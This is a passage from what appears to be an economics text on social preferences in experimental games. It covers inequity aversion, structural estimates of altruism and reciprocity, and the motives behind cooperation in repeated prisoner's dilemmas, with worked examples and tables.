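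The predictions in the last row are extreme because utility is linear. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, each dollar the dictator gives changes their utility by 2β − 1 until the split is equal, so they give nothing if β is below one half and $10 if it is above. A gift of $3 therefore requires a mistake, exact indifference or a curved utility function.

Andreoni and Miller's efficiency-minded participants are also a problem for inequity aversion, because they kept nothing when giving was cheap and so ended up far behind the recipient. If the recipient gains two dollars for each dollar the dictator gives up, the Charness-Rabin model can explain this choice as long as the weight on the recipient's payoff is above one third even when the dictator is behind. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) uses a simpler function that adds a fixed fraction of the other person's payoff to the player's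 own, so a player would help a richer person as readily as a poorer one.

### What a single decision reveals

In an ultimatum game, a responder who accepts a share s below one half gets s and is behind by 1 − 2s. Rejecting gives both players zero. The responder is indifferent when

s − α(1 − 2s) = 0, so α = s/(1 − 2s).

If 30 percent is the lowest share a responder will accept, α is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The estimate rises steeply as the share approaches one half:

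| Lowest acceptable share | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 2 | 4.5 |

Offers usually come in steps, so most responders' choices only narrow α to a range. Someone who accepts $4 out of $10 but rejects $3 has an α between 0.75 and 2. If a responder rejects everything short of an equal split, and the highest offer they rejected was 45 percent, α is at least 4.5 but has no known upper limit. A responder who accepts every offer reveals only a maximum, and may even be glad that the proposer is getting more.

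To measure β, a researcher can ask a dictator to choose between the unequal allocation (20, 0) and an equal one, (x, x), for various values of x. The dictator values the unequal allocation at 20 − 20β and the equal one at x, so if she is indifferent between them, β = 1 − x/20. If she is indifferent at x = 14, for example, her β is 0.3. A dictator who chooses (20, 0) even over (20, 20) reveals only that β is at most 0, and one who prefers (0, 0) to (20, 0) reveals that it is at least 1.

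An ordinary dictator game gives only bounds on each player's β, which is at most one half if the player keeps everything and at least one half if the player gives half. An equal offer in an ultimatum game doesn't establish even these bounds, as Manski's example showed.

### The original parameter values

Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of α and β to match behavior in earlier ultimatum games. They set α to 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.5 for 30 percent, 1 for 30 percent and 4 for 10 percent. Responders with these values would accept offers of at least 0, 25, 33 and 44 percent of the money, respectively. Fehr and Schmidt set β to 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.25 for 30 percent and 0.6 for 40 percent.

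Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental Economics: Where Next?*, objected that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen these values instead of estimating them. Fehr and Schmidt replied in *On Inequity Aversion* (2010) that they had based the distribution on ultimatum games and then used the same distribution to explain behavior in other games. This is a more demanding test than choosing new values for each game.

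The reply is strongest where the predictions don't depend on the exact values. A proposer in an ultimatum game offers half whenever β is above one half, so 0.55 fits those offers as well as 0.6. But the difference matters in a public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 1.6. If the others contribute everything, a player who holds back one point gains 0.6 points and ends up one point ahead of each of them, so contributing that point is worthwhile only if β is at least 0.6. Full cooperation is therefore possible at 0.6 but not at 0.55, and we can't tell from the ultimatum offers which value is right.

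### Allowing for mistakes

Structural estimation replaces hand-picked values with the α, β and λ that make the observed choices most likely. For a choice between allocations A and B, the logit rule becomes

Pr(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−λ × [U(A) − U(B)])).

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the player's decisions. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, giving every player one more point always raises a player's utility by one unit. This fixes the scale of utility, so λ can be estimated separately, but only if the payoffs vary enough.

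Suppose that a player who is well ahead can give up 10 points to raise the other person's payoff by 20. Giving changes the player's utility by 30β − 10. If the gift would instead be worth 40 points to the other person, the change is 50β − 10. Two quite different players could have these probabilities of giving:

| Decision | β = 0.3, λ = 1 | β = 0, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Give up 10 to add 20 | 27% | 27% |
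| Give up 10 to add 40 | 99% | 27% |

A researcher who observed only the first decision could not distinguish a fairly generous player who rarely errs from a selfish player who errs often, no matter how many times each repeated it. The price of giving has to vary both when the player is ahead and when they are behind, because choices made while ahead contain no information about α. If λ is zero, the data contain no information about either weight.

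### Adding beliefs

A proposer's choice in an ultimatum game also depends on beliefs, so Bellemare, Kröger and Van Soest estimated preferences from the choices of proposers, responders and dictators together with the proposers' stated chances of acceptance. They added squared terms to the Fehr-Schmidt function, so that the disutility from inequality could rise faster or slower as the gap widened. Their model predicted choices better, and with less noise, when it used the stated beliefs than when it assumed that proposers knew the true acceptance rates. Preferences varied considerably across the Dutch population. They mattered less for proposers' choices than for those of dictators and responders, because proposers were also responding to the risk of rejection.

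*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) points out that this model rules out both altruism and pure selfishness, which may partly explain why the estimates showed so much inequity aversion. Measuring beliefs doesn't solve this problem, since altruistic players are still fitted with a model that doesn't allow for altruism.

### Letting the data define the types

Bruhin and colleagues estimated social preferences without deciding in advance which kinds to look for. They recruited 200 students in Zurich, of whom 174 came back three months later to make the same decisions. In each session, the students made 117 choices between two allocations of money to themselves and an anonymous partner. In 39 of these, the student was a dictator and the partner made no move. The other 78 repeated the same choices after a kind or unkind move by the partner, so the researchers could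 estimate separate terms for reciprocity.

The 39 dictator decisions came in three sets of 13. In one set, the student was behind the partner in both allocations; in another, ahead in both; and in the third, behind in one and ahead in the other. The decisions within each set differed in c, the number of points the student had to give up to change the partner's payoff by one point. A student who gives up c points to raise the partner's payoff by one point must put a weight of more than c/(1 + c) on that payoff. Many of the decisions had a low c, so that the experiment could distinguish selfish students from mildly altruistic ones. The researchers dropped 14 students who switched back and forth as c rose, because their estimated λ was close to zero and their weights could not be identified from the data.

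In a model with one set of preferences for all 160 remaining students, the estimated weight on the partner's payoff is 0.08 when the student is behind the partner and 0.26 when the student is ahead. Both weights are positive, so the model can explain choices to hurt the partner only as mistakes. Yet up to 20 percent of students paid to lower the partner's payoff in some decisions.

The researchers therefore estimated finite mixture models. These have the same form as the strategy frequency estimation method, except that each type has its own preference weights and λ, and the algorithm finds these values along with the type's share. The researcher has to choose only the number of types, K. To do this, Bruhin and colleagues calculated the probability τ_ik that student i belongs to type k, and then

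normalized entropy = −Σ_i Σ_k τ_ik × ln(τ_ik) / [lnL(K) − lnL(1)].

The numerator is small when the model assigns nearly everyone to a single type with near certainty. The denominator is the improvement in log-likelihood over the model with one type. Three types had the lowest value in both sessions, and the estimates for two and four types changed significantly between sessions. In the table, each cell gives the first session's estimate followed by the second's:

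| | Strongly altruistic | Moderately altruistic | Behindness-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 41% / 36% | 47% / 54% | 12% / 10% |
| Weight on partner when behind | 0.159 / 0.193 | 0.065 / 0.061 | −0.437 / −0.328 |
| Weight on partner when ahead | 0.463 / 0.494 | 0.130 / 0.095 | −0.147 / −0.048 |
| λ (per point) | 0.018 / 0.019 | 0.032 / 0.049 | 0.008 / 0.015 |

The first session's estimates imply that a strong altruist would pay 86 cents to give the partner an extra dollar when ahead and 19 cents when behind. A moderate altruist would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind. A behindness-averse student would pay about 30 cents to take a dollar away from a partner who was ahead. (The article reports 78 cents, apparently from dividing 0.437 by 1 − 0.437, but the weight on the student's own payoff is 1 + 0.437.) When behindness-averse students were ahead, their weight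 on the partner's payoff did not differ significantly from zero.

The values of λ show how noisy the choices were. When one option was better by 100 units of utility, a moderate altruist in the first session chose it 96 percent of the time and a behindness-averse student only 69 percent.

None of the three types dislikes inequality both when ahead and when behind, as people do in Fehr and Schmidt's model. This may be because of who took part, since Bellemare and colleagues found less inequity aversion among young and highly educated people. Bruhin and colleagues also cite Kerschbamer and Müller's study of 3,500 people in Germany, in which about two-thirds disliked inequality in both cases.

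The options may matter too, because the Zurich students could never choose an equal split. In an experiment by Güth, Huck and Müller, 71 percent of proposers chose (10, 10) over (17, 3), but only 33 percent chose (9, 11) over (17, 3). Under the Fehr-Schmidt model, replacing an equal split with one slightly worse for the proposer should make little difference to proposers' choices unless α is very large.

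### Is there a selfish type?

No purely selfish type appeared among the Zurich students, even in the estimates with four types. The method did find a selfish type in simulations that included one. Random mistakes by selfish students don't explain the moderate altruists' choices either. A selfish student who made mistakes would lower the partner's payoff as often as raise it when both cost the student the same, but moderate altruists almost never lowered it.

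Earlier experiments often classified about half of participants as selfish, including 47 percent in Andreoni and Miller's. A moderate altruist looks selfish if helping always costs more than 15 cents per dollar, so the prices offered probably explain some of this difference. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, also found three stable types, but theirs were altruistic, inequality-averse and predominantly selfish. The number of types is therefore more consistent across the two studies than the types themselves. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, conclude from a wider review that purely selfish people are a minority.

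### Retesting the students and predicting new choices

The mixture model assigned 121 of the 160 students (76 percent) to the same type in both sessions. If the two assignments had been unrelated, about 41 percent would have matched. The altruistic types were more stable than the behindness-averse type. Only 9 of the 19 students first assigned to that type were assigned to it again three months later. Within each session, the model gave nearly every student a probability close to one of belonging to a single type. But about a quarter of the students changed type between sessions, so those probabilities overstate how well the model can identify a lasting trait.

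The types' shares and their weights on the partner's payoff did not change significantly between sessions, but the values of λ did. All three rose, which suggests that the students made fewer mistakes in the second session.

In the second session, the students also played ten trust games as the second player. Once the first player had trusted them, they could keep 1,200 points and leave the first player with nothing, or give up between 0 and 900 points, depending on the game, so that the first player received 900. Without the reciprocity terms, the second session's estimates imply that a strong altruist should return trust if it means giving up at most about 660 points, and a moderate altruist only if it means giving up at most about 94.

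The researchers compared three ways to predict these choices, along with choices in two games where students could pay to reward or punish the other player. All three include personality, cognitive ability and demographic variables. The table gives the share of the variation in behavior that each explains:

| Predictors | Trust games | Reward and punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Personal characteristics alone | 5.9% | 3.5% |
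| Adding the preferences of the student's type | 34.9% | 26.7% |
| Adding each student's own estimated preferences | 34.3% | 25.1% |

The types predict slightly better than the individual estimates, although they use only 12 preference parameters rather than 640. The individual estimates contain more noise, but people of the same type may still differ in their preferences. Combining the individual and type estimates raised the explained share to 37.4 percent in the trust games and 30.2 percent in the others.

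Some predictions failed. The behindness-averse students should have returned trust only by mistake, but at low and moderate costs they returned it about as often as the moderate altruists. Both altruistic types punished players who had chosen 900 points for themselves and 300 for the student instead of 600 each, although the estimates implied that they would never punish. In both cases the students were reacting to what someone had just done to them, and the model seems to have underestimated how much this mattered.

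### Pooling the estimates

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 145 estimates of α and 144 of β from 40 articles. Their pooled means, in the version of December 2022, are close to one half for α and one third for β:

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean | 0.467 | 0.331 |
| 95% interval | 0.302 to 0.642 | 0.266 to 0.396 |
| Mean from strategic games | 0.83 | 0.23 |
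| Mean from individual choices | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Adjusted for possible publication bias | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 values, mean | 0.85 | 0.315 |

A responder with the pooled α would reject shares below 24 percent, and a dictator with the pooled β would give up (20, 0) for (14, 14) but not for (13, 13). But the pooled values are averages of very different estimates. In the raw data, 57 of the 145 estimates of α were zero or negative, and α was larger than β in only 57 of the 140 cases with estimates of both. Sampling error accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation between estimates.

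Estimates of α from strategic games, such as the ultimatum game, are more than three times as high as those from individual choices. One likely reason is that a responder who rejects a low offer may be punishing the proposer as well as avoiding an unequal outcome, but α is calculated as if the responder cared only about the outcome. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) used ultimatum games to measure α and reported an average of 1.18.

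The evidence on publication bias is mixed. Estimates with larger standard errors tend to have higher values of α and lower values of β, and Nunnari and Pozzi had to impute standard errors for 78 of the 289 estimates. But the means of α and β both remain clearly positive after the adjustment for publication bias, and they found no compelling evidence of selective reporting.

Fehr and Schmidt's chosen values have almost the same average β as the later estimates but a much higher average α. Nearly half of that average comes from the 10 percent of people with an α of 4. They represent responders who reject almost any offer below an equal split, and such choices show only that α is above some minimum. Replacing 4 with 10 would raise the average from 0.85 to 1.45 but would raise the lowest share these responders accept only from 44 to 48 percent.

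A pooled mean can also fail to describe anyone in the sample. To include the first session of the Zurich experiment, Nunnari and Pozzi averaged its three types into a single α of −0.042. Someone with this α would be very slightly altruistic when behind and would never pay to reduce a richer partner's payoff, although the behindness-averse students did.

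## Separating reactions to intentions from concerns about outcomes

Part of the α measured in ultimatum games may reflect punishment of an unkind proposer rather than a dislike of being behind. If so, the measured α overstates how much responders would pay to avoid the same split when nobody had chosen it. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) note that outcomes and intentions usually occur together outside the laboratory, and that experimenters had also found them hard to separate.

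### Kindness as a number

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, measured how kind an action is by comparing it with the alternatives. Given what a player expects the partner to do, the player's options would give the partner various payoffs. Rabin takes the highest of these and the lowest that is not wasteful (an option is wasteful if another would make one person better off and nobody worse off). The midpoint is the partner's equitable payoff, and

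kindness = (payoff given − equitable payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff),

where the lowest payoff in the denominator includes wasteful options. A player's utility is their own payoff plus the partner's kindness multiplied by (1 + the player's own kindness). Returning kindness therefore raises utility, and so does returning unkindness.

Take a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.2, R = 0.8, P = 0.2 and S = 0. If the partner cooperates, the player can give them 0.8 or 0. The equitable payoff is 0.4, so cooperating has a kindness of 0.4/0.8, or 1/2, and defecting has a kindness of −1/2. The same two values apply if the partner defects. The table shows the player's utility when both people expect cooperation and when both expect defection:

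| Both expect | Player's action | Own payoff | Partner's kindness | Player's kindness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | C | 0.8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.55 |
| Cooperation | D | 1.2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1.45 |
| Defection | C | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −0.75 |
| Defection | D | 0.2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −0.05 |

Players cooperate if they expect mutual cooperation and defect if they expect mutual defection, so both outcomes are equilibria. If all the payoffs double, defecting on a cooperator gives 2.65 and cooperating gives only 2.35, so only mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Rabin intended this result, because he assumed that people are less willing to sacrifice for fairness when they have to give up more. If the partner has no choice but to cooperate, their kindness is zero, and the player defects however large or small the payoffs are.

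Rabin points out that unconditional altruism can't explain both equilibria, because someone who gives up 0.4 to raise a cooperator's payoff by 0.8 should also give up 0.2 to raise a defector's payoff by 1. Inequity aversion can explain both, even if players don't care about each other's intentions. In this game, a Fehr-Schmidt player with β above one third cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector.

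Kindness also makes utility depend on beliefs about beliefs, which turns an ordinary game into a psychological game. Suppose two people would rather go to the same event, but he prefers opera and she prefers boxing. She goes to boxing. If he thinks she expected to meet him there, he doesn't resent her choice and goes too. If he thinks she expected him at the opera, her choice looks like a deliberate snub, and he may go to the opera even though this leaves both of them worse off. Because her action and the payoffs are the same in both cases, Rabin concludes that no change to the payoffs of an ordinary game could produce both responses.

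### Kindness when players move in turn

Rabin's theory treats players as choosing complete strategies at the same time, even when one player moves first. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, it therefore allows an equilibrium in which the second mover would cooperate even after a defection. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, avoid this problem by having players update their beliefs, and therefore their view of the other's kindness, after every move. They also measure kindness in payoff units, without dividing by the range of possible payoffs. A player's utility is their own payoff plus Y × own kindness × the other's perceived kindness, where Y is the player's sensitivity to reciprocity.

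Their example has T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. The second mover always defects after a defection. Suppose the first mover cooperates and believes the second mover will cooperate in return with probability p. The first mover then expects the second mover to get 2 − p, whereas defecting would have given the second mover 0. The kindness of cooperating is half the difference, or 1 − p/2. A first mover who is certain of cooperation in return is therefore half as kind as one who expects none.

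Cooperating in return lowers the second mover's payoff by 1 point and raises the first mover's by 2. It is worthwhile if 2Y × (1 − p/2) is above 1, or equivalently if Y is above 1/(2 − p). In equilibrium, p has to match the actual probability that second movers return cooperation, so they always do if Y is above 1 and never do if Y is below 0.5. Between those values, they return it with probability 2 − 1/Y.

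The two theories predict different effects of changing the stakes. Doubling every payoff in this example doubles what the second mover gives up by cooperating but quadruples the reciprocity term, since both kindness values double. Second movers would then always return cooperation if Y were above 0.5. Varying the stakes could therefore help distinguish the theories, provided that Y doesn't change with the size of the payoffs.

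### Combining outcomes and intentions

Neither theory gives people any concern about unequal outcomes as such. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, began by asking 111 students in Zurich to rate hypothetical divisions of 10 Swiss francs, from −100 for the most unkind to +100 for the kindest. These were the average ratings when the other person kept 8 francs and gave the student 2:

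| What the other person could have done | Rating |
|---|---|
| Any division in whole francs | −71.9 |
| Give 2, 5 or 8 | −70.6 |
| Give 2 or 8 | −47.7 |
| Give 2, with no alternative | −31.5 |
| Give 2, with only worse alternatives | −9.1 |

The students judged the same 2-franc offer much less harshly when the other person had no reasonable alternative, but still considered it somewhat unkind when that person had no choice at all. They were more forgiving if the other person could be generous only by keeping 2 francs and giving away 8. The students were giving opinions about hypothetical situations, and none of them had to pay to act on those opinions.

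In the resulting model, the kindness of an act is the player's payoff minus the other person's, multiplied by an intention factor. The factor is 1 if the player gets less than the other person and that person could have given them more, or if the player gets more and the other person could have given them less. Otherwise it is ε, a number between 0 and 1 (not the tremble probability). A player with ε = 1 responds only to outcomes, and one with ε = 0 responds only to intentions. A parameter ρ measures how strongly the player reciprocates. In a fuller version of the model, people don't blame a proposer for refusing an alternative that would only have reversed an unequal split.

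### Offers that nobody chose

One way to estimate ε is to remove the proposer's choice. Blount (1995) compared ordinary ultimatum offers with offers set by chance or by a third party with no stake in the result. As Falk and Fischbacher report, responders accepted a given offer much more often when chance had set it, though some still rejected very low ones. If a responder has ρ = 2 and ε = 0.2, their model predicts these acceptance rates:

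| Share offered | Proposer chose the offer | Chance set the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 35% |
| 20% | 21% | 100% |
| 30% | 54% | 100% |

Acceptance of ordinary low offers depends only on ρ, while acceptance of chance offers depends on the product ερ. Observing both therefore identifies ε, as long as responders don't accept everything. In the first row, ε is 7/35, or 0.2. A dictator game alone can't identify ε because the gift depends only on ερ. A gift of 30 percent, for example, implies that the dictator's ερ is 2.5, which fits both a strong reciprocator with a moderate concern for outcomes (ρ = 5, ε = 0.5) and a weaker one who cares only about outcomes (ρ = 2.5, ε = 1).

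The difference also appears in rewards. In an earlier experiment, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found that participants rewarded and punished less when a random device had chosen the other player's action. Charness (2004) studied a game in which a worker receives a wage and then chooses how much costly effort to provide. Effort rose less steeply with the wage when chance or a third party, rather than the employer, had set it.

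However, removing the proposer's choice changes more than the intention behind the offer. Rejecting an offer set by chance takes money from a proposer who has done nothing wrong, so a responder may accept it out of fairness to the proposer while disliking the split as much as if the proposer had chosen it. Some people may also consider a lottery a fair procedure, whatever its result.

### The same offer with different alternatives

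Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, kept the proposer responsible and changed the alternatives. In their mini-ultimatum games, a proposer could offer (8, 2), which meant 8 points for the proposer and 2 for the responder, or one other split. Accepting (8, 2) and rejecting it led to the same payoffs in every game, so any model based only on final payoffs predicts the same rejection rate. The table gives the actual rates, along with the kindness of offering (8, 2) according to two of the theories, if the proposer expects the responder to accept:

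| Alternative to (8, 2) | Rejected (8, 2) | Kindness, Dufwenberg-Kirchsteiger | Kindness, Falk-Fischbacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 44% | −1.5 | −6 |
| (2, 8) | 27% | −3 | −6ε |
| None | 18% | 0 | −6ε |
| (10, 0) | 9% | 1 | −6ε |

The drop from 44 to 9 percent is strong evidence against models based only on outcomes, including Fehr and Schmidt's. But some responders also rejected the offer when the proposer had no choice, which a purely intention-based theory can explain only as a mistake. The paper concludes that neither kind of model is enough by itself.

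Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory also gets the order of the top two rows wrong. It treats (8, 2) as less kind when the alternative was (2, 8), because the responder could have had 8 points instead of 5. The responders evidently didn't expect proposers to put themselves that far behind. Falk and Fischbacher's fuller model allows for this and correctly predicts fewer rejections in the second game than in the first. (Their article prints the acceptance formulas for these two games the wrong way round.)

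Their model fits the other rows poorly. It predicts the same rejection rate in the last three games, however much people differ in ρ and ε, because each person's intention factor is ε in all three. The observed rates fell from 27 to 18 to 9 percent. Each drop represents only about four of the 45 responders, but the Zurich ratings also show that people give some credit for not choosing a worse option.

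### Controls for the other motives

A trustee who returns money may be repaying the investor's trust, or may want to share with someone who has less. Cox (2004) used three games to separate these motives. The first was an ordinary trust game. In the second, the trustee could not return anything, so investors could not hope to get money back. In the third, the experimenter gave each investor and trustee the amounts that an investor's decision had produced in the first game, so the trustee had no act of trust to repay. The difference between what trustees returned in the first and third games measures reciprocity, because trustees in both games started with the same division of the same amount of money.

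Trustees returned more when the investor had chosen to trust them, but they also returned some money in the control. Counting all the returned money as reciprocity would therefore overstate it. Different people played each game, so the comparison gives an average effect and can't identify which individuals were reciprocators.

Cox's approach also works for punishment. EconPort's *Mini-Ultimatum Game Experiment*, a set of teaching materials, adds two dictator games to a small ultimatum game. If proposers share less when the responder can't punish them, fear explains some of their generosity in the ultimatum game. If responders choose the payoffs (0, 0) over (8, 2) less often when the proposer hasn't made a decision, negative reciprocity explains some of the rejections.

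Charness and Levine (2007) separated an employer's choice from its result by adding luck. The employer chose a high or low wage, and chance then raised or lowered it. A worker could therefore end up with the same final wage from a high choice and bad luck as from a low choice and good luck. Workers could then pay to reward or punish the employer, and at the same final wage they treated employers better if they had chosen the high wage. Unlike in Blount's comparison, the employer made a real choice in both cases.

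### Estimating a response to unseen beliefs

These experiments can show that intentions matter on average without measuring the strength of anyone's reciprocity. Estimating Y for an individual is harder because the other player's kindness depends on beliefs. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's example, a second mover who returns cooperation must have a Y of at least 1/(2 − p), where p is now the second mover's belief about how likely the first mover thought repayment was. The same observed cooperation therefore shows that Y is at least 0.5 if p is 0, but at least 1 if p is 1.

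The first mover's action can be even more misleading, because a selfish player may cooperate where a reciprocal one defects. Suppose the second mover's Y is above 1, so they will match the first mover's action. A selfish first mover who understands this cooperates, because cooperation earns 1 point and defection earns 0. A strongly reciprocal first mover, with a Y above 1, may also cooperate, but in another equilibrium they defect because they believe the second mover expects them to defect and plans to defect in response. They see this plan as unkind and accept a lower payoff to hurt the second mover.

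A researcher fitting the model must therefore decide which equilibrium each pair was playing, or measure the beliefs. Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, asked participants what they expected the other player to do and what they thought the other player expected them to do. About 80 percent of first movers chose an action that was best for their own payoff, best according to the reciprocity theory, or both. Nearly all the others were kinder than the theory predicted. The second movers' behavior was consistent with the theory.

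The 80 percent figure may overstate the support, since it includes players whose choices selfishness explains equally well. Players' beliefs about other players' beliefs were accurate on average in the prisoner's dilemma but biased in the mini-ultimatum game, so a researcher who assumed equilibrium beliefs in that game would have calculated the wrong kindness values. Asking players for their beliefs is also risky, because someone who has just punished another player may report expectations that justify the punishment.

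### Punishing an act or judging a person

Levine (1998) proposed a different reason for reacting to the proposer's choice, which is that it reveals what kind of person the proposer is. Each player has an altruism value a, which is negative for spiteful people, and cares more about the payoffs of altruists. The weight a player puts on another person's payoff is

(own a + r × other's a) / (1 + r),

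where r, between 0 and 1, is how much the other person's character matters. Rejecting (8, 2) costs the responder 2 points and the proposer 8, so it is worthwhile if the weight is below −1/4. A slightly spiteful responder with a = −0.2 and r = 0.5 would reject if they thought the proposer's a was below −0.35. If chance had set the offer and they considered the average person neither altruistic nor spiteful, their weight would be −0.13, and they would accept. This account requires beliefs about the proposer's character but none about the proposer's expectations, so standard game theory can handle it.

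Levine's account can also explain most of the mini-ultimatum results. Choosing (8, 2) over (5, 5) suggests that the proposer is selfish. Choosing it over (2, 8) is much weaker evidence of selfishness, because most people would do so, and an offer made with no alternative is no evidence at all. Choosing (8, 2) over (10, 0) could be evidence of generosity, but only if a fair number of proposers would have chosen (10, 0). The results of Cox and of Charness and Levine have a similar explanation, since investors and employers who act generously give evidence that they are generous people.

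To separate the two accounts, an experimenter could show responders how the proposer had treated somebody else, and then set the offer at random. If responders rejected more offers when the proposer had been mean to the other person, that would support Levine's account, because the responders would have no unkind act toward them to punish. Alternatively, the experimenter could tell responders so much about a proposer beforehand that one more offer would barely change their opinion. If they still punished a mean offer, the offer itself must matter, apart from what it reveals about the proposer.

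### How much is reciprocity?

The mini-ultimatum games give a rough idea of how often intentions determined responders' decisions. A responder who rejected (8, 2) because of the split alone would reject it in all four games. Apart from errors, such people can therefore make up at most 9 percent of responders. Most of the 44 percent who rejected it when an even split was available must have been reacting to the alternatives. Inequality may still have mattered to them, because some responders may reject an offer only if it is both unequal and deliberate.

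In the Zurich ratings, students rated the 8-to-2 split with no alternative 44 percent as unkind as the same split when every division was possible. They rated a gift of 8 out of 10 francs with no alternative 66 percent as kind as the same gift when every division was possible. Reactions to outcomes alone therefore made up a larger part of their judgments of generosity than of meanness.

Reciprocity has a smaller role in structural estimates. Bruhin and colleagues estimated reciprocity and concern about outcomes from the same students' choices. The effect of a kind or unkind move was smaller than the weight students put on their partner's payoff when they were ahead, though the same estimates predicted too little punishment in new games. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger describe the earlier evidence as mixed. One study they cite found that only the final distribution mattered, while several others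 found that both motives did, with the clearest signs of reciprocity in responses to unkindness.

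## Why different motives produce the same cooperation

Reciprocity, inequity aversion, altruism and selfish foresight can each lead a player to cooperate with a cooperative partner. The payoffs determine how strong each motive has to be. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 50, R = 40, P = 25 and S = 12, the required strengths are low enough that many players with different motives would make the same observed choices.

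### How strong each motive has to be

A selfish player does best by cooperating with a GRIM partner if the continuation probability δ is at least 0.4. The other motives can produce cooperation even in a single round.

An altruist values each outcome at their own payoff plus w times their partner's. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 40 + 40w and defecting is worth 50 + 12w, so the altruist cooperates if w is at least 10/28, or about 0.36. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 12 + 50w and defecting is worth 25 + 25w, so the altruist cooperates if w is at least 0.52.

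An inequity-averse player who defects on a cooperator earns 50 points but ends up 38 ahead, so defecting is worth 50 − 38β to them. Cooperating is worth 40, so they cooperate if β is at least 10/38. They never cooperate with a defector, because they would earn less and also fall behind.

| Motive | Cooperates with a cooperator if | Cooperates with a defector if |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish foresight | δ ≥ 0.4 and the partner plays GRIM | Never |
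| Altruism, one round | w ≥ 0.36 | w ≥ 0.52 |
| Inequity aversion, one round | β ≥ 0.26 | Never |

Now suppose that two people cooperate in every round at δ = 0.75. Their record is consistent with all three motives, and it says very little about how much either person cares about the other. An altruist facing a GRIM partner cooperates if

δ ≥ (10 − 28w)/(25 − 13w).

At w = 0.2 the minimum δ is about 0.2, so a player who is too selfish to cooperate in a single round cooperates readily in a repeated game. The formula also applies to spiteful players, whose w is negative. At δ = 0.75, any w above −0.48 satisfies it. Someone who would pay 47 cents to take a dollar away from their partner would still cooperate, because they value the future points more than the harm.

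### Beliefs about the partner

The 0.4 threshold assumes that the player is sure the partner will cooperate until someone defects. Dal Bó and Fréchette also use a stricter, risk-based threshold, above which GRIM is the better choice for a selfish player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play GRIM or ALLD.

Against a GRIM partner, playing GRIM instead of ALLD gains 15/(1 − δ) − 25 points. Against an ALLD partner it loses 13 points. The gain is at least as large as the loss if δ is at least 23/38, or about 0.61. More generally, the player should choose GRIM if they believe the chance of a GRIM partner is above 13/(15/(1 − δ) − 12):

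| δ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a GRIM partner needed | 100% | 72% | 50% | 27% | 9% |

When the probability of another round is between 0.4 and 0.61, mutual cooperation is possible in equilibrium, but a selfish player will cooperate only if they think most partners are cooperative. A researcher who didn't measure beliefs might mistake a selfish player who is optimistic about partners for an altruist. Above 0.61, selfish players defect only if they are pessimistic about whether partners will cooperate.

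The sucker's payoff S affects only the risk-based threshold. Lowering S from 12 to 0 raises that threshold to 0.70 but leaves the other threshold at 0.4, because a player who is sure the partner will cooperate never expects to receive S. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, 56 percent of participants cooperated in the first round of their seventh supergame when δ was above the risk-based threshold, compared with 16 percent when it was not. In some treatments above the threshold, most participants still defected.

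Selfish calculation seems to be a better explanation of why people decide to cooperate than of what they do afterward, since Backhaus and Breitmoser found that participants' strategies were not best responses to expected payoffs.

Altruists also need to consider what the partner will do. Applying Hashidate's formula to this game, an altruist who puts the chance of cooperation at q cooperates in a single round if

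w ≥ (13 − 3q)/(25 + 3q).

If everyone in a group has w = 0.45, each person cooperates only if they think the other player has a more than 40 percent chance of cooperating. Universal cooperation and universal defection are then both equilibria under the same payoff matrix and preferences. Hashidate shows that this can happen when the loss from cooperating with a defector (P − S, here 13) is larger than the gain from defecting on a cooperator (T − R, here 10).

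Inequity-averse players can need even more confidence that the other player will cooperate. With the pooled estimates of α = 0.47 and β = 0.33, a player cooperates in a single round only if they think the chance of this is above 92 percent. A player who defects may therefore dislike inequality as much as the average participant in those studies.

### Reputation when the last round is known

If everyone knows how many rounds there will be, selfish players should never cooperate. Defecting is better in the last round, whatever happened before. The choice in the second-to-last round can't change this, so defecting is better there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

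Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that the argument that selfish players defect in every round can fail if one player thinks there is a small chance that the other always plays tit-for-tat. A selfish player who defects while the partner is cooperating reveals that they are not playing tit-for-tat, and both then defect for the rest of the game. The selfish player therefore earns more by imitating tit-for-tat until near the end.

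Suppose that Ana and Ben play three rounds. Both are selfish, but Ana thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Ben plays TFT. In equilibrium they would make these moves:

| Round | Ana | Ben, if selfish | Ben, if he plays TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C |
| 2 | C | D | C |
| 3 | D | D | C |

In round 3, the last round, Ana defects because there is no later cooperation to preserve, and a selfish Ben does the same. He also defects in round 2, since nothing he does then can change her move in round 3.

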